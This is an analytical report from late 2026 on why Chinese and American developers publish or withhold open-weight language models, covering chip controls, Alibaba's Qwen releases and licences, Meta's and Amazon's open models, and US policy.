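Chinese companies also spend much less on data centres. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure.

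A chip shortage makes open weights attractive because a developer with too few chips cannot serve many customers itself. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies in other countries can run the model on chips that the developer is not allowed to buy. The developer gives up most of the revenue from those companies' customers, but it might not have been able to serve them anyway.

Open weights also make it easier to move away from American hardware, because chipmakers can adapt their products to a model they can inspect. When MiniMax published a video model called H3 in August 2026, 16 chipmakers and developer communities, including Huawei's chip division, announced support for it that day. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies away from expensive closed systems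 and towards efficient models that customers can run locally. Zhang writes for Global Times, a state newspaper, but Ma's reasoning is similar to that of Jin and colleagues.

Jin and colleagues looked for this effect by counting forks on GitHub, which are copies of code that programmers make in order to change it. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks rose by an average of 0.143 per language-model repository associated with China and 0.012 per repository associated with the United States. The difference is statistically interesting but small in practice. If it had lasted a whole year, each Chinese repository would have gained about seven extra forks. Fork counts measure what programmers copy, which may have little to do with why a company publishes its weights.

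The same study found that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that need less computing power after the 2022 controls. The team describes all these patterns as consistent with an effect of US policy but does not claim to have proved one. Both governments had also supported open-source AI before the controls became strict, so the controls probably strengthened an existing preference. They cannot explain why Alibaba would publish one flagship model and withhold the next, since it faced the same restrictions throughout.

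### Which models Alibaba opened

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| By May 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Closed |
| By May 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Text-only version open, custom licence |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open, Apache 2.0 |
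| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba has kept publishing its small models and has usually kept its largest ones closed, except for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Qwen3.8-Max. Bloomberg reports that in November the company again promised smaller versions of the new generation.

In the three months after the February release, Alibaba kept three of its most capable models closed and started charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool. The DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* interprets these changes as an attempt to earn money from the best models instead of reaching as many users as possible, and notes that they followed turnover in the Qwen team's leadership. New leaders may have reinforced the policy of keeping top models closed, but they did not start it, because Alibaba had kept every Max model closed since the line began in January 2025.

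Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max at the beginning of August and promised to release the weights the following week. It did so on 13 August, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). Qwen described it on the model card as the first open release of a Max-class model.

The downloadable version is less capable than the hosted version Alibaba sells. It accepts only text and always reasons before it answers. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer immediately, has built-in tools and handles a million tokens by default. In February, by contrast, the downloadable Qwen3.5 could read images and video.

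#### What Alibaba gains

Free weights can bring customers to Alibaba's cloud. A programmer who learns to work with a small Qwen model on a laptop may later want a larger one, or a service that someone else maintains. On the model card for Qwen3.8-Max, the Qwen team recommends using the model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted service. The team directs users who don't want to manage servers to Alibaba's cloud.

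Most companies that want to use the largest open-weight models have little choice but to pay someone to host them. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each. The weights alone would fill 35 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while Qwen3.5 needed eight, and very few companies can afford to run the larger model themselves. Only Alibaba offers the full version, but other hosting companies can compete on price, so Alibaba also loses some business by publishing the weights.

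Alibaba's position against its rivals seems to have influenced which models' weights it released. It released the weights of Qwen3.5, which ranked third among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index in February, and of Qwen3.8-Max, which in August ranked below Moonshot's Kimi K3, also an open model, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. It withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max, which was the best Chinese model when it came out, and of Qwen4-Max, which beat Moonshot's latest open model in Alibaba's own coding tests.

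This makes commercial sense. Customers will not pay much for exclusive access to a model if they can download a better one, so Alibaba gives up less by publishing the weaker one. But four releases are too few to establish a rule, and Alibaba has not given this reason for its choices.

#### Did Alibaba follow the government?

The August release could also be a response to Xi. In the same few days that Xi spoke and Moonshot presented Kimi K3, Alibaba announced that its next large model would be open. Lambert and Brand called the decision a big change. The timing does not show which event mattered more to Alibaba, or whether it had decided earlier.

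Alibaba's decision in November to keep Qwen4-Max closed, only four months after the speech, is more informative. If the government had ordered leading companies to publish their best models, Alibaba would have been unlikely to withhold this one so openly.

The evidence suggests that both state encouragement and company interest drive open releases, with the companies deciding which models to release. The government makes openness politically welcome and pays for some of the work, while chip controls make it harder to earn money in other ways. Under these conditions, Alibaba has behaved much like any cloud company that uses free products to sell paid ones.

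### Charging for open weights

A developer that depends on selling models is in a harder position than Alibaba, because any hosting company can sell access to an open model without paying its creator. Several developers' licences now require large users to pay or negotiate.

Qwen3.8-Max's licence resembles the permissive MIT licence, but a company must credit Alibaba if its use of the model exceeds 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Companies that sell access to the model, or a coding assistant based on it, need a separate agreement once that business earns more than $50 million a year. This last condition would not apply to Airbnb's customer service, but it could easily apply to a successful coding tool like Cursor. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

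MiniMax had also tightened its licences by July. Brand wondered then whether Xi's speech would persuade the company to return to fully open terms. Alibaba's choice a few weeks later suggests that the speech did not end restrictive licensing in general.

Developers can also delay releasing the weights. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, with a score of 46, although nobody could download it yet. The best models with available weights scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

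A delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights gives hosting companies time to prepare their software, and it can give the developer time to test safeguards, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. It also leaves the developer as the only seller until the weights are released. Counting a model as open from its announcement makes open models look slightly closer to the frontier than they are.

### The return of American open models

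In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October, Nathan Lambert showed how far Chinese companies had come to dominate open-weight models (Lambert, 2026). His timeline of key models has 11 entries between Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and August 2026. Ten are Chinese, including one from Alibaba, the Qwen3 family. The American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted after DeepSeek's success that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Nvidia followed in March 2026 with Nemotron 3, which it designed to run on its own chips. Unlike Alibaba with Qwen, Nvidia also publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models.

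Meta was moving away from open weights. It released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but withheld Behemoth, the most powerful one, and by the end of the year it was reportedly planning a closed successor. According to Luong, Meta was worried partly because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had used Llama to improve their own models.

In October 2026, several Western companies published open models within days of one another (Capelouto, 2026, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, Semafor). One newcomer was Reflection AI, a start-up that *The U.S. has a new horse in the race* (Nusca, 2026) presented as a challenger to China. Meta then returned with the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open.

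Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that these releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than any Western one. Meta's licence could limit the benefit. A company that earns more than $20 million a month must get a separate licence before it uses the model in its products, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". The conditions also apply to text that the model produces, which makes it legally risky to train another model on that text. The licence allows internal research and internal applications.

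#### Amazon Ergo

Amazon took the lead among American developers of open-weight models on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared its new model, Ergo, with other open models and the best closed ones. DeepSWE tests software engineering, AutomationBench-AA office automation, and Terminal-Bench Science research tasks in a computer terminal. Amazon took the last set of tasks from its own businesses and kept them out of Ergo's training.

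| Model | Origin and weights | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | US, open | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US, open | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Muse Spark Open | US, open | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam | US, open | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China, open | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
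| GLM-5.3 | China, open | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US, closed | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |

Ergo came close to Kimi K3.1 Pro on the two tests of everyday agent work but was well behind it in science. It beat Kimi on Amazon's private tasks. That result deserves less weight, even if none of the test data went into training, because Amazon chose the tasks and understands that kind of work better than its competitors do.

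Ergo was three points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 20 points behind it on the private tasks and 40 behind in science. Open models had shown the same weakness in unfamiliar work throughout the year, and it is not specific to Chinese developers.

Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives a more independent comparison. For each open model, he found the first closed model that had scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. He counted only closed models that were available to the public. On 3 December, Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, scored 337 and was 93 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model was therefore about three months behind the best Chinese one.

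Thinking Machines had held the American lead only briefly. It launched Inkling 2 Small in early November, before the weights were available for download. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the model scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' main index, which would make it the best open-weight model from outside China once the weights were released. Amazon included it among open-weight models less than four weeks later. The American lead now changes hands as quickly as the Chinese lead did in early 2026.

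#### How many people use them

Ergo is too new for its download figures to mean much. Older American models have been more popular than their test scores suggest. Lambert and Brand found that the larger gpt-oss model and Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model of similar size and age. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had about six times as many as the tenth-placed model in its own size group. Chinese models still led in total downloads.

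Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and quality. Some companies presumably prefer an American supplier for legal or political reasons, and until recently they had few to choose from. Amazon says its customers had asked for an open-weight model from a US provider (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). If that demand is as strong as these findings suggest, Ergo could take customers from Chinese developers without outperforming Kimi K3.1 Pro.

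### Why the best American models stay closed

American developers spend heavily on experiments, data and computing, and they treat the resulting knowledge as a trade secret. Luong argues that closed weights help protect it. A competitor who has a model's weights can examine its structure, retrain it and sell the result, while one who can only send it questions has to work from the answers. Anthropic's complaints about distillation show that even the answers can be useful.

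Closed weights also protect revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic earn much of their money by selling access to their best models, and if they published the weights, they would have to compete with every hosting company. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss without risking much revenue because the model was much weaker than the ones it was selling. Safety is another reason to keep weights closed, since a developer cannot recall them once they are published. Mark Zuckerberg has reportedly said that Meta would not publish models capable of superintelligence.

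Companies that earn their money from something other than models have more reason to release open weights. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models. Amazon rents out servers, and it developed Ergo together with a new chip system for running models quickly. A customer who chooses Ergo may well run it on Amazon's hardware. Alibaba makes nearly the same calculation with its small Qwen models.

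Meta's releases in October followed Alibaba's pattern even more closely. Meta launched a closed model, Muse Wonder, days before it published the weaker Muse Spark Open. Lambert thinks the open model was probably an older version of Muse Spark with additional safety training. Large technology companies in both countries often publish a model good enough to attract developers while selling a better one.

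Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax fit this explanation less well, because they depend on selling models yet publish their best ones. Openness brings them attention that they could hardly buy, and foreign customers who would not send data to a Chinese service may still use the weights. They also have the strongest reasons to tighten their licences or delay their releases. China's position probably depends more on whether these companies can earn enough from open models to pay for the next generation than on whether Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max.

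### Washington's policy

The US government also wants American companies to publish open models. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treated them as important to American leadership and proposed national marketplaces where researchers could buy computing time without depending on the largest technology companies. The Department of Energy has since started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme for open models in science.

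Luong judged in March that no American effort matched the scale or coordination of China's. Lambert argues for more investment in American open models through a private effort, the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project. By December, American companies had closed part of the gap without a coordinated national programme, which weakens the case that only state direction can produce competitive open models.

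The US government has been less sure what to do about Chinese models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" during the summer. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, welcomed that outcome. The House committees' November proposals were narrower than a general ban, mainly covering government work and critical infrastructure.

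Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the committees called for an American alternative. Ergo still scores below the best Chinese open model, but Amazon says it is among the cheapest models available. A company that avoids Chinese weights now gives up about three months of progress.
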